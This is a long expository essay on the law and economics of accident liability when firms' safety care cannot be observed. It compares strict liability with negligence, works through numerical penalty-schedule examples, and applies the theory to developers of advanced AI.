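# Setting liability for technological accidents when safety precautions cannot be observed

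## Why penalties must depend on harm when care is hidden

Liability law determines when a person or firm that causes an accident must pay for the harm. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying gives potential injurers a reason to prevent accidents. Economists of law mostly study this second effect. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, traces this research to informal contributions by Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner in the early 1970s and to John Prather Brown's 1973 mathematical treatment.

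Liability is difficult to set when nobody outside a firm can tell how careful it was. If a chemical plant explodes or an AI system wipes a hospital's records, a court can see the damage, but it usually cannot see how hard the engineers looked for the fault beforehand. Hidden care is precaution that courts, regulators and insurers cannot observe or prove. When care is hidden, a penalty can depend only on what happened. A liability schedule, written L(h), sets the penalty an injurer owes for each possible level of harm h, including h = 0. The problem is to find schedules that lead a firm to take the right precautions even though nobody can check them. The theory was developed for accidents involving cars, blasting and pollution, and some legal scholars now apply it to the developers of advanced AI.

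### The accident model

The basic model has one injurer, and victims who can do nothing to protect themselves. The injurer spends an amount x on care. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Society bears both the cost of the care and the expected harm, so the total social cost is

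x + p(x)h.

Efficient care, written x\*, is the level that minimises this sum. If the injurer can vary care continuously, x\* satisfies −p′(x\*)h = 1, so the last dollar of care lowers expected harm by one dollar. If care comes in discrete steps, the injurer should take each further step that costs less than the expected harm it removes. Some accidents still happen at x\*, because further care would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent. Everyone in the model is risk neutral, so a 10% chance of losing $50m counts the same as losing $5m for certain.

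Suppose a firm is about to release a product whose failure would cause $50m of harm to outsiders, and the firm can choose among three levels of care.

| Care | Cost of care | Accident risk | Expected harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $5m | $5m |
| Moderate | $1m | 4% | $2m | $3m |
| High | $3m | 3% | $1.5m | $4.5m |

Moderate care is efficient. Moving from no care to moderate care costs $1m and removes $3m of expected harm. Moving from moderate to high care costs another $2m and removes only $0.5m more.

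### What a court has to know

Under strict liability the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was, so L(h) = h in the notation above. The firm's expected cost is then x + p(x)h, which is the sum that society wants to minimise and is shown in the last column of the table. The firm chooses moderate care because that option has the lowest expected cost. The court need not know what the firm did, or even that there were three options. It can look odd that a firm that took exactly the right care still pays $50m in four cases out of every hundred, but the payment does not imply blame.

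Under negligence, the injurer pays only if its care fell below a legal standard. Suppose the court sets the standard at moderate care and can see what the firm did. With no care, the firm expects to pay $5m. With moderate care, it spends $1m and owes nothing. High care would cost it $3m for no further benefit, so it again chooses moderate care. Brown showed that both rules produce efficient care when the court is well informed.

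The two rules require very different information, though. Shavell (2018) stresses in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, setting aside whether the defendant caused it. A court applying negligence must also establish what care the firm took and what care it should have taken. To work out what care the firm should have taken, the court needs to know p(x), even for precautions the firm never tried.

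If no one could ever prove a lack of care in court, the firm in the example would pay $0 for no care, $1m for moderate care and $3m for high care. It would take no care, and society would bear $5m instead of $3m. A court can also wrongly set the standard at high care. Moderate care then costs the firm $1m plus $2m in expected damages, the same $3m total as high care. The firm is indifferent between the two, although high care costs society $1.5m more.

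Charging every firm a fixed fee F regardless of fault would not help. A firm that spends x on care would pay x + F whether or not harm occurred, so it would minimise its costs by setting x to zero. A firm has a reason to spend money on care that nobody sees only if it pays more when harm occurs than when it does not. Strict liability for the full harm is the simplest payment schedule with this property, though others can work too. In a passage that Shavell quotes, Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that because a trial can inquire only in limited detail, the safest way to secure care may be "to throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken."

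### The Hand formula

American lawyers call the negligence calculation the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). An injurer is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the amount by which it would have lowered the probability of the loss, and L is the size of the loss. In the example, moderate care has a burden of $1m and removes six percentage points of risk from a $50m loss, which is worth $3m, so omitting it is negligent. Failing to go from moderate to high care is not negligent, because the extra burden is $2m and the expected loss would fall by only $0.5m. Applied perfectly, the formula identifies the efficient level of care.

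In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence liability fails even if efficiency is the only goal, partly because courts make mistakes. He imagines a precaution that costs $900 and lowers the risk of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point. It reduces expected harm by $1,000, so the injurer ought to take it. But Weil says the injurer will do so only if it expects a court to hold it liable more than 90% of the time when it skips the precaution and an injury follows, and few courts are that accurate.

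The 90% figure is right if the precaution removes the whole risk, or if damages cover only the extra harm caused by the omission. If a negligent firm owes the entire loss, the threshold can be much lower. In the $50m example, if a court detects a lack of care with probability q, the firm compares expected damages of $5m × q with the $1m cost of moderate care, so it takes care whenever q exceeds 20%. (If the court awarded only the share of the harm that moderate care would have prevented, the threshold would be one third.) A negligence rule can therefore induce care despite considerable judicial error, at least when the omission is fairly visible, but not when care is hidden and q is close to zero.

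Weil notes that small errors may lead a firm to spend more than x\* on care, because a little extra care lowers the chance of an adverse verdict. If the errors are large, extra care barely affects the verdict, so the firm spends too little.

The most common reply to Weil's article was that courts do not actually use the formula. Juries seldom have numbers for B, P and L, and they go by a looser sense of what is reasonable. Weil answers that the looser tests are still rough attempts at the same balance, and that their roughness makes the errors worse. This seems right as a point about incentives, because a jury working from intuition still has to find out what the firm did and decide whether it was enough.

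### What a developer can and cannot prove

Shavell gives the example of a construction firm deciding whether to replace an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep it, knowing that a victim would struggle to prove a clear need for a newer one. Under strict liability, the firm would pay for any crane accident, so it weighs the replacement properly. Shavell argues more broadly that care has many dimensions and that courts enforce only some of them. A court may misjudge what a precaution costs, be unable to observe it (how often a driver checks the mirrors), or not know it exists (a new test that a blasting firm could have run).

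Much safety work inside a technology developer is hard to observe, as in the example of the mirrors. A log can show that a test took place, but not whether the tester tried hard to break the system. Staff attention leaves little trace, and a decision by managers not to give an AI system wider access to the company's network leaves even less. Outsiders also see little of what is recorded. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the way leading developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems is largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Most outside assessments rely on public information, and a developer that does share internal information can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this opacity makes it hard to verify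 safety claims or to assign liability after an accident.

Outsiders can observe some of a company's precautions. *Operational Agency* (2026) lists things a court could examine: safety logs, risk assessments, the robustness of safeguards, arrangements for human oversight and the choice of training constraints. Courts in product cases already admit a company's internal safety reports to show what it knew. Auditors with deep access could also examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors without access to a firm's operations cannot test whether its controls work in practice. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest. They put current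 practice at the first level and judge the top two not yet feasible.

A developer's care is partly documented and partly hidden. As Shavell points out, a court cannot include in its standard any component of care that it cannot observe. Negligence can therefore induce documented care but does not influence hidden care, whereas strict liability influences both. A firm facing negligence alone might also spend its money on whatever precautions look best on file.

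Negligence also gives a developer little reason to invent precautions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that a standard of reasonable care would require AI developers only to adopt established safety practices, although nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. This slightly overstates the law, because courts can demand more than customary precautions. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at stake. But the radio already existed, and anyone could find out its price. A court can hardly fault a firm for failing to use a safety technique that nobody has discovered, while a strictly liable firm gains from discovering it.

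According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century because victims struggled to prove that manufacturers had been negligent, though the doctrine has since moved back towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings.

### How much care, and how much activity

The discussion so far covers only the level of care, or how carefully a firm does something. Strict liability and negligence also differ in how they affect the level of activity, or how much of it the firm does, even when the court sees everything. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of drivers. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care never pays for an accident, so the driver ignores the remaining danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive.

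Let z be the number of times an injurer engages in the activity and b(z) its benefit from doing so, which rises by less each time. Society wants to maximise b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), which requires that the benefit of engaging once more equal x\* + p(x\*)h. A strictly liable injurer faces that cost. A careful injurer under negligence faces only x\*, so it engages in the activity too often. Suppose that the product in the $50m example is worth $2m to the firm before it pays for care. Under negligence the firm spends $1m on moderate care, keeps $1m and releases the product. Society gains $2m but bears $3m in care and expected harm, so it is $1m worse off. Under strict liability the firm would not release the product. If the firm sells in a competitive market under negligence, the price leaves out the remaining harm, so customers buy too much.

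Negligence can also discourage activity that would benefit society. Weil borrows an example of a factory that can remove its pollution with a $120 smokestack. At low output it earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm; at high output it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm. At low output the smokestack costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the owner need not build it and keeps the full $1,000. Expanding would oblige the owner to build it, leaving $980, so the factory stays small. Society would do better with the large factory and its smokestack ($980) than with the small, polluting one ($890). Under strict liability the owner would have to pay for any harm, and so would compare the same two figures and expand.

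Weil adds a choice that the literature had neglected, which he calls the mode of activity, such as driving a heavy SUV instead of a small car. Courts rarely ask whether someone should have picked the safer mode. They may demand more care from the riskier one, but he shows that this may not be enough. In one of his calculations, as the potential loss grows and the required care rises from $100 to $1,000, the expected harm left on third parties rises from about $241 to about $2,049. A developer choosing between a narrow tool and an agent with wide permissions would have the same skewed incentives.

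Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure, a problem the one-injurer model leaves out. The usual remedy is to deny damages to careless victims, but then the court has to judge the victim's care. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. Weil therefore favours keeping negligence where the victim is a customer or employee who agreed to take on the risk. The case for strict liability is strongest where outsiders bear the harm and can do little to avoid it, as with an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen.

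### Harm too large for the simple rule

Strict liability works in the $50m example because the harm comes to light, the firm can pay for it, and every accident is the same size. The last two assumptions look especially doubtful for advanced AI. Harm is heavy-tailed when very large losses are probable enough to dominate the average, or even to make it infinite. Harm is uninsurable when it is too large, uncertain or correlated for any insurer to cover at a price the injurer would pay, or so large that no court could collect the damages. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, a developer that is liable for L(h) = h will in practice leave most of the expected harm out of its calculations, because nobody could collect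 the damages for the largest accidents.

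## Which penalty schedules produce efficient care

Strict liability for the full harm leads a firm to take efficient care because it makes the firm's costs identical to society's. But it is enough for the two costs to change by the same amount as the firm takes more or less care, and in simple cases many other penalties achieve this.

### The general condition

A firm that spends x on care expects to pay E[L(h) | x], the average penalty over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability at that level of care. The firm minimises

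x + E[L(h) | x],

while society wants to minimise x + E[h | x]. The firm therefore stops at the efficient level x\* only if, at that point, an extra dollar of care lowers its expected liability by as much as it lowers expected harm.

This condition ensures only that the firm can't save money by changing its care slightly. The firm might still save money with a large change, such as taking no care and accepting the penalties. So x\* + E[L(h) | x\*] must also be no higher than the firm's total expected cost at any other level of care. When care comes in steps, this comparison is the only requirement.

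Setting the penalty equal to the harm, L(h) = h, leads any firm to take efficient care. Shavell notes that this still holds when care has many dimensions, and when care changes the whole distribution of harm instead of the chance of a single loss.

Other penalty schedules can also produce efficient care. In the $50m example, suppose the firm owes a flat penalty T for any accident and nothing otherwise. Moderate care costs $1m and lowers the chance of paying T by six percentage points, so the firm prefers it to no care if 0.06T exceeds $1m, or T exceeds about $16.7m. High care costs another $2m and lowers the chance by one more point, so the firm stops at moderate care as long as T is below $200m. A court could set the penalty at half the harm, or at three times the harm, and a firm that released the product would still take moderate care, which is the efficient level.

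The range is this wide only because the firm has three options. Suppose another firm can vary its care continuously, with an accident risk of p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x), where x is its spending on care in millions of dollars. Its risk is 10% if it spends nothing and falls by about 63% with each extra $1m. For a $50m accident, the efficient level of care is about $1.61m. A penalty of $16.7m would induce only $0.51m of care, and a penalty of $200m would induce $3m. Only a penalty of T = $50m would induce this firm to take the efficient level of care.

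A court usually does not know which precautions a firm has available, and this narrows the choice of schedule much further. Suppose a precaution costs c and shifts a small probability ε from a harm of h₂ to a smaller harm of h₁. It is efficient if c < ε(h₂ − h₁), and the firm adopts it if c < ε(L(h₂) − L(h₁)), where L(h) is the penalty for harm h. If the difference between the penalties does not equal the difference between the harms, the firm chooses wrongly whenever c falls between these two limits. To avoid this for every possible precaution, the two differences must be equal for every pair of harms, so L(h) = h + k for some constant k.

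In *Accidents Happen*, Sproul and Zilberman (2011) reach a similar result in a model of polluting firms whose regulator sees only outcomes. They show that when the regulator cannot set standards or quantities, only a system with the same marginal incentives as strict liability achieves the optimum.

### The constant and the level of activity

The constant k has no effect on care, since the firm pays it whatever happens. *Risk-Sharing in the Design of Environmental Policy* (Segerson, 1986) counts any payment equal to damage plus a constant as full liability. But k affects whether the firm engages in the activity at all, and most schedules that induce the right care give the wrong incentive for that decision.

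Penalties of $20m and $150m both lead the firm to take moderate care in the three-option example. With a $20m penalty, the firm expects to spend $1.8m on care and damages, so it releases a product worth $2m even though the expected cost to society is $3m. With a $150m penalty, it expects to spend $7m, so it withholds a product worth $5m that would have benefited society. The firm makes the right decision about every product only if its expected payment equals expected harm, which is $2m here.

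A regulator could correct a penalty that is too low by charging a fee for each release. A $20m penalty plus a $1.2m fee brings the firm's expected payment to the required $2m. But to calculate the fee, the regulator has to know that the accident risk at efficient care is 4%, which it will seldom know if it cannot see the firm's care. Setting k to zero and charging the actual harm avoids this calculation.

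A negative k is a subsidy. Suppose the government pays the firm $50m if no accident happens and nothing if one does. An accident still leaves the firm $50m worse off, so it takes moderate care. Sproul and Zilberman study subsidies of this general kind because they can work even when a firm could not pay damages. They warn, however, that where prevention lowers the probability of accidents, the subsidy must be paid in every period, including those with no accident. In the example it would cost taxpayers $48m on average to reduce total social cost by $2m, and the firm would want to release even worthless products to collect the money. (They also propose a compulsory mutual insurance scheme that keeps the payments within the industry.)

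### Accidents of different severity

So far every accident has caused the same harm. Suppose instead that an accident costs $10m with probability 0.9 and $410m with probability 0.1. The mean harm is still $50m. If the firm can affect only the chance of an accident, a flat charge of $50m per accident gives it the right incentive, because its expected payment equals expected harm at each level of care.

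The firm can also adopt a containment measure, such as a mechanism that quickly cuts a failing system off from the systems connected to it. The measure costs $1m and does nothing to prevent accidents, but it lowers the chance that an accident becomes a large one from 10% to 2%. This reduces the mean harm per accident from $50m to $18m. If the firm takes moderate care, the accident risk is 4%, so containment reduces expected harm by $1.28m.

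| With moderate care | Without containment | With containment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | $1m | $2m |
| Mean harm per accident | $50m | $18m |
| Expected harm | $2m | $0.72m |
| Total social cost | $3m | $2.72m |
| Firm's expected cost, flat $50m charge | $3m | $4m |
| Firm's expected cost, L(h) = h | $3m | $2.72m |

Under the flat charge, the firm skips containment because it costs $1m and doesn't reduce what the firm owes after an accident. Lowering the charge to $18m, the mean harm for a firm with containment, would not help because the firm would still owe the same amount with or without it. Containment lowers the probability of a large accident by 0.32 percentage points (8% of 4%) and raises that of a small one by the same amount, so the firm adopts it only if the penalty for a large accident exceeds the penalty for a small one by at least $312.5m. The difference in harm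 is $400m, so setting the penalty equal to the harm, L(h) = h, is enough.

Containment also reduces the value of prevention. Once the firm has containment, moderate care removes only $1.08m of expected harm, compared with $3m without it. A firm that pays for actual harm takes this into account. Under a flat $50m charge, a firm with containment would still value moderate care at $3m and might buy prevention that costs more than the expected harm it removes.

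The same reasoning applies to what a firm does after an accident has begun. Sproul and Zilberman observe that earlier economic models of accidents covered either precautions beforehand or clean-up afterwards, but not both. In their examples, a firm that has released hazardous material can warn the public and remove the pollutant. It has a reason to do so if it must pay for the harm that remains, but not if it owes a fixed sum, or owes nothing because it met a standard of care before the accident. They conclude that a due-care rule can be optimal only if such efforts are impossible or the rule covers them too.

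Legal limits on damages can remove the incentive for containment as effectively as a flat charge. The survey *Tort Damages* (Arlen, 1998) criticises courts that excuse foreseeable but very large losses under the doctrine of proximate cause, which limits liability to sufficiently direct consequences. If a court cut the $410m award to $100m and left the small award at $10m, the gap would be $90m and containment would save the firm only about $0.29m. A payment ceiling, the most that anyone can collect from a firm, would have the same effect.

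### When accurate damages are worth having

Distinguishing a $410m loss from a $10m loss takes experts and time in court. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that this effort has no social value to the extent that injurers do not know how much harm they might cause when they choose their precautions. *Information and the aim of adjudication* gives the example of a careless driver, who knows that carelessness makes accidents more likely but cannot foresee who will be hurt or how badly. If drivers can predict only the average harm, more precise damages do not change how they drive, and the extra cost is wasted.

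If a firm in the two-severity example has no containment measure and cannot predict how bad an accident would be, it behaves the same way whether the court charges $50m for every accident or the measured loss from each one.

The same distribution of harm can arise in a different way. Suppose that nine firms in ten know their accidents would each cause $10m of harm, and the tenth knows its accident would cause $410m. A low-harm firm should take no care, because moderate care would cost $1m and remove only $0.6m of expected harm. The high-harm firm should take high care, because moving from moderate to high care costs $2m and removes $4.1m of expected harm. A flat $50m charge would lead every firm to take moderate care, whereas damages equal to the actual harm would lead each firm to take the right level.

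Accurate damages also give firms a reason to find out what harm they might cause, as Kaplow and Shavell point out. If a firm in this group does not know whether its accidents would be small or large, its best choice is moderate care, which has an expected social cost of $3m. If it finds out before choosing, the expected cost falls to $2.43m. It would therefore pay up to $0.57m for the research under accurate damages, but nothing under a flat charge, because the findings could not affect what it owed. For a new technology, this incentive may be the most valuable effect of measuring harm carefully, because developers can often learn more before release about how their systems might fail and how badly.

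The parties to a lawsuit have reason to fight over the amount of damages whether or not it affects anyone's precautions. If they dispute whether a loss was $10m or $410m, each side has $400m at stake. Kaplow and Shavell find that such stakes often make private incentives to prove damages excessive.

Litigation costs also affect how much a firm should pay. A lawsuit takes up lawyers' and judges' time on top of the harm from the accident, and Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. He concludes that a liable firm should bear the harm plus everyone's litigation costs. Since the firm already pays its own, its payment should equal the harm plus the costs borne by the victim and the public. If those costs came to $10m in the $50m example, the right payment would be $60m.

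### When the firm misjudges the harm

A firm responds to the penalties it expects, and its expectations may be wrong. *Optimal Liability when the Injurer's Information about the Victim's Loss is Imperfect* (Polinsky, 1987) points out that the standard result assumes the injurer knows the victim's loss before deciding whether to engage in the activity. It shows that the best level of liability generally differs from the loss when the injurer's information is imperfect. In its model, strict liability and negligence perform equally well if damages equal the loss, but strict liability generally leads to better behaviour if damages are set at the best level for each rule.

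Damages need no adjustment when a risk-neutral firm knows only the average harm at each level of care. Under strict liability the firm expects to pay that average, so by the general condition it still has the right incentive given what it knows. Systematic error is more serious. Suppose the firm in the $50m example believes that an accident would cost only $15m. It then expects moderate care to save it $0.9m, which is less than the $1m cost, and takes no care. Doubling all damages would raise the expected saving to $1.8m and restore moderate care. But the court would need to know how wrong the firm was, and the same multiplier would worsen the error of a firm that overestimated its harm.

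Firms and their potential victims may also disagree about how likely harm is, with no way to show who is right. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, finds that the level of precaution follows the injurer's beliefs under strict liability and the victims' beliefs under negligence. If the injurer thinks harm less likely than the victims do, the best rule is strict liability with damages above the loss. If the injurer thinks harm more likely, negligence is better. A confident developer releasing an AI system that outsiders regard as dangerous resembles the first case, which gives a reason to charge the developer more than the harm even if nobody can establish that its confidence is misplaced.

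### Firms that dislike risk

The results so far depend heavily on the assumption that firms are risk-neutral. A risk-averse firm would pay more than $5m to avoid a 10% chance of losing $50m, so it treats the risk itself as a cost on top of the expected payment. This is a reason to set damages below the harm.

A hypothetical firm with $60m in assets has logarithmic utility, a standard way to model someone for whom each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. It chooses among the original care levels and owes $50m in damages if held liable. Moderate care costs $1m and leaves a 4% risk of liability, so the average total cost is $3m, but the firm would accept a certain loss of up to about $5.3m instead. It therefore does not release a product worth $4m, even though that is $1m more than the product's social cost. If damages are $30m, the firm releases the product and still chooses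 moderate care. If victims can bear the uncompensated $20m without much hardship, society gains about $0.6m after subtracting the burden of the risk the firm still bears.

Shavell proves the general result for strict liability without insurance: the best damages equal the harm if injurers are risk neutral and fall below it if they are risk averse. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, shows how this works when care reduces the severity of harm. Let k now stand for the share of the harm that the injurer pays. (Franzoni's model has a fixed accident probability p and harm h(x) that falls with care.) The injurer minimises

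x + p × k × h(x) + R(k × h(x)),

where R is the risk premium, the extra amount it would pay for certainty. Raising k makes the injurer more careful and shifts risk from the victim to the injurer. As k approaches one, the gain from extra care disappears, because the victim has almost no uncompensated loss left for that care to reduce. The injurer's risk burden remains. So a small cut in damages below full compensation sacrifices almost no useful deterrence, relieves the injurer of some risk, and leaves the victim with a loss small enough to bear easily.

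The best share also depends on how risk-averse the victims are. Franzoni gives the example of a person with an income of $70,000 who faces a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The expected loss is $500, but with fairly mild risk aversion, removing the risk is worth $583 to that person. More risk-averse victims should receive higher damages.

Insurance weakens the case for lower damages. If both sides can insure at a fair price, Shavell finds that damages should again equal the harm, even when insurers cannot observe care. Franzoni considers the more realistic case in which administrative expenses take 30% to 40% of the premium. Damages should then be less than the harm only if injurers pay more for insurance than victims do, relative to the losses covered. He thinks this is plausible because liability insurers also pay for legal defence and for monitoring their customers.

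Risk aversion never justifies removing liability altogether when some care is hidden. In Segerson's example, a regulator can inspect the design of a hazardous waste landfill but cannot watch how carefully workers handle the waste each day. Even if the regulator enforces the right design and victims are risk neutral, the operator should bear part of the loss from a leak. A stricter design standard cannot make up for abolishing liability. Segerson therefore opposed proposals to excuse polluters that complied with environmental regulations, but allowed that there might be reasons to limit what they owed.

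Much of this may not apply to large companies. Sproul and Zilberman treat the corporations behind major environmental accidents as risk neutral because those corporations maximise profits. Segerson thinks they may be risk averse about the largest claims, citing the near-collapse of the pollution insurance market in the 1980s. The model supports lower damages only for a firm that would otherwise bear the whole loss. A firm that would go bankrupt long before paying for a catastrophe in full already escapes much of the risk, so a discount for risk aversion would be hard to justify.

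### Outcomes as evidence of care

A court that cannot observe care can still infer something about it from the outcome. Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) uses this idea to model contracts between a principal, such as an employer or an insurer, and a risk-averse agent whose effort the principal cannot observe. The best contract ties the agent's pay to the outcome, and the strength of that tie depends on what each outcome reveals about effort.

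Let f(h | x) be the probability of outcome h at care level x. Holmstrom's formula uses the ratio f_x/f, the proportional change in that probability when the agent takes slightly more care. If the ratio is negative, more care makes the outcome less likely, so the outcome suggests carelessness. The contract should depart from ideal risk sharing in proportion to this ratio, adjusted for risk aversion, so that agents do worse after outcomes that suggest carelessness and better after those that suggest care.

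Applied to the two-severity example, the theory looks at how much likelier each outcome becomes when the firm omits a precaution.

| Outcome | Relative likelihood if the firm omits moderate care | Relative likelihood if a firm with moderate care omits containment |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.94 | 1 |
| $10m accident | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| $410m accident | 2.5 | 5 |

If the firm's only choice is whether to take moderate care, a large accident is no more a sign of carelessness than a small one. Holmstrom proves that in such cases, if the insurer is risk-neutral, the best policy charges the customer the same deductible for any accident. Charging more for a larger accident, when its size is a matter of luck, would add risk without improving care. When containment is possible, a large accident is five times as likely if the firm skipped it, so the penalty should rise with severity.

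Under L(h) = h, the firm pays more after a large accident because it has done more damage, whereas in Holmstrom's theory it pays more because a large accident is stronger evidence that the firm skipped a precaution. The resulting penalties can differ considerably. If containment affected $410m and $800m accidents equally, both would be equally strong evidence against the firm, and Holmstrom's theory would not justify charging more for the larger one.

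The theory also covers evidence other than the harm itself. Under Holmstrom's informativeness principle, an additional signal can improve a contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the outcome does not already provide. For example, if a machine breaks down and the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more if that part was outside his control than if he maintained it. Even a noisy signal, such as casual supervision, has some value if it costs nothing. Under mild conditions, a pass-or-fail finding can also improve on the outcome alone. To save money, the principal can investigate only after bad outcomes, or at random. Imperfect safety logs may therefore deserve some weight when a court sets the penalty, even if they could never prove negligence.

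According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the informativeness principle as the most robust result in the study of hidden action, and it has influenced regulation and insurance. The principle establishes only that a signal has some value, which may be tiny. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that the gains from more precise signals can fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens.

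Harris and Raviv (1979) find no benefit from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because a contract that places all the risk on the agent already solves the incentive problem. Strict liability for the full harm is such a contract. If a court can collect $410m from a risk-neutral firm after a large accident, also asking whether the firm had installed containment does not improve the firm's incentives. Evidence about care becomes useful when the firm is risk averse or when something, such as a payment ceiling, keeps it from bearing the full loss.

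## Marginal deterrence: why worse choices need larger penalties

A firm chooses what to build as well as how carefully to build it. If a dangerous product earns more than a safer one, the firm's choice depends on how much more it would owe for the dangerous product. When a more harmful act carries a larger penalty than a less harmful one, the difference gives the firm an incentive to choose the less harmful act. This incentive is called marginal deterrence.

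The idea of marginal deterrence is much older than the economics of accidents. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces economic writing on law enforcement to Montesquieu, Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Beccaria argued that if two crimes do unequal harm but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the worse one when they gain more from it. Economists then largely ignored law enforcement until 1968, when Gary Becker modelled an offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment, which is the severity of the punishment multiplied by its probability.

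Becker's model seems to imply that punishments should be extreme. A risk-neutral offender is deterred equally by a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, but the state saves money by catching fewer people. *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence* (Wilde, 1992) describes the resulting puzzle that the state should apparently make capture as unlikely, and the sanction as severe, as it can for every crime.

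In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published 1970), Stigler objected that offenders also choose how serious a crime to commit. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, the threat of punishment no longer deters an attacker from murder. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 "had just as well take $5,000." Stigler concluded that expected penalties must rise with the offender's gain, so that a larger crime never brings a larger net profit.

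That rule suits theft better than it suits commercial products. Stigler saw little reason to count a criminal's gain as a benefit to society, but a firm's earnings usually reflect something its customers value. The difference between the penalties for two products should therefore match the difference in harm, regardless of the difference in profit.

### A choice between two products

Suppose a firm can release one of two products. Product A earns $12m and causes $10m of expected harm, while Product B earns $40m and causes $100m. These earnings are net of every cost except liability, and they equal each product's value to society before subtracting the harm.

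| | Product A | Product B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $12m | $40m | $0 |
| Expected harm | $10m | $100m | $0 |
| Net benefit to society | $2m | −$60m | $0 |
| Firm's profit, flat $30m expected penalty | −$18m | $10m | $0 |
| Firm's profit, expected penalty equal to harm | $2m | −$60m | $0 |

A flat expected penalty of $30m, three times the harm from A, makes A unprofitable but leaves B worth $10m, so the firm releases B. Changing the amount would not help, because any flat penalty reduces the profit on both products equally, and B always earns $28m more than A. The firm releases B if the penalty is below $40m and neither product if it is higher. If the expected penalty instead equals the harm from each product, the firm releases A.

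Other penalties would also work for this firm. It chooses A whenever the expected penalty for A is below $12m and the expected penalty for B is more than $28m higher. Charging a third of the harm would be enough, because A would then earn $8.7m after liability and B $6.7m. If the charge were a quarter of the harm, the firm would choose B, which would earn $15m compared with $9.5m for A. Charging twice the harm would keep B off the market but would also stop the firm from releasing A, even though A benefits society. Stigler similarly argues that doubling or halving a well-designed set of criminal penalties distorts the deterrence of small offences.

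Penalties have to rise in line with harm across the whole range, as they do for precautions, because firms have different options that a regulator usually cannot see. If every firm had exactly the two options above, the regulator could charge nothing for expected harm of up to $10m and impose a ruinous penalty for anything worse.

Mistakes by courts reduce this difference. Stigler observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it raises the expected penalty for obeying the law. Suppose a court mistakes harm from A for harm from B, or the reverse, with probability ε. The expected penalty for A becomes $10m + $90m × ε, which exceeds A's earnings once ε is above about 2.2%. The expected penalty for B stays above B's earnings until ε reaches 67%. In this example, even rare errors would drive the safer product off the market without making the dangerous one profitable.

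### How steeply penalties should rise

In economic models of marginal deterrence, an authority chooses how hard to look for offenders and how severely to punish them. Detection costs money, and penalties cannot exceed a maximum. The results depend heavily on whether the authority can detect different acts at different rates.

Shavell (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, compares people who decide whether to commit one harmful act with people who choose among several. If the authority detects every act at the same rate, sanctions may need to rise more steeply with harm for people who choose among several acts, so that those who still commit an act choose a less harmful one. If the authority can direct its enforcement effort at each act separately, the best sanctions are the same for all acts.

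Equal fines can still produce unequal expected penalties if the chances of detection differ. Suppose the largest possible fine is $200m. An agency that searches separately for the harm from each product could charge $200m in either case, but detect the harm from A 5% of the time and the harm from B 50% of the time. The expected penalties would then be $10m and $100m, equal to the expected harms. If one general inspection detects both harms 50% of the time, the fines must be $20m for A and $200m for B to produce the same expected penalties.

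*Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (Shavell, 1991) distinguishes general enforcement, which can detect many kinds of offence, from specific enforcement, which detects only one. A police officer on patrol is an example of general enforcement. Under general enforcement, the best sanctions are low for minor acts, rise with harm and reach the maximum only for the worst acts. If all enforcement is specific, extreme sanctions are best for every act under a wide range of assumptions. A court that hears whatever claims victims bring is closer to general enforcement because it cannot decide to detect small harms less often, so the liability schedule itself has to rise with harm.

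*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models people who can each choose any level of a harmful activity. An enforcement authority monitors all levels at the same rate but can vary prosecution and punishment by level. In this model, the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise by less than the harm does, and the law should permit some very minor acts. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may rise by less or by more than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

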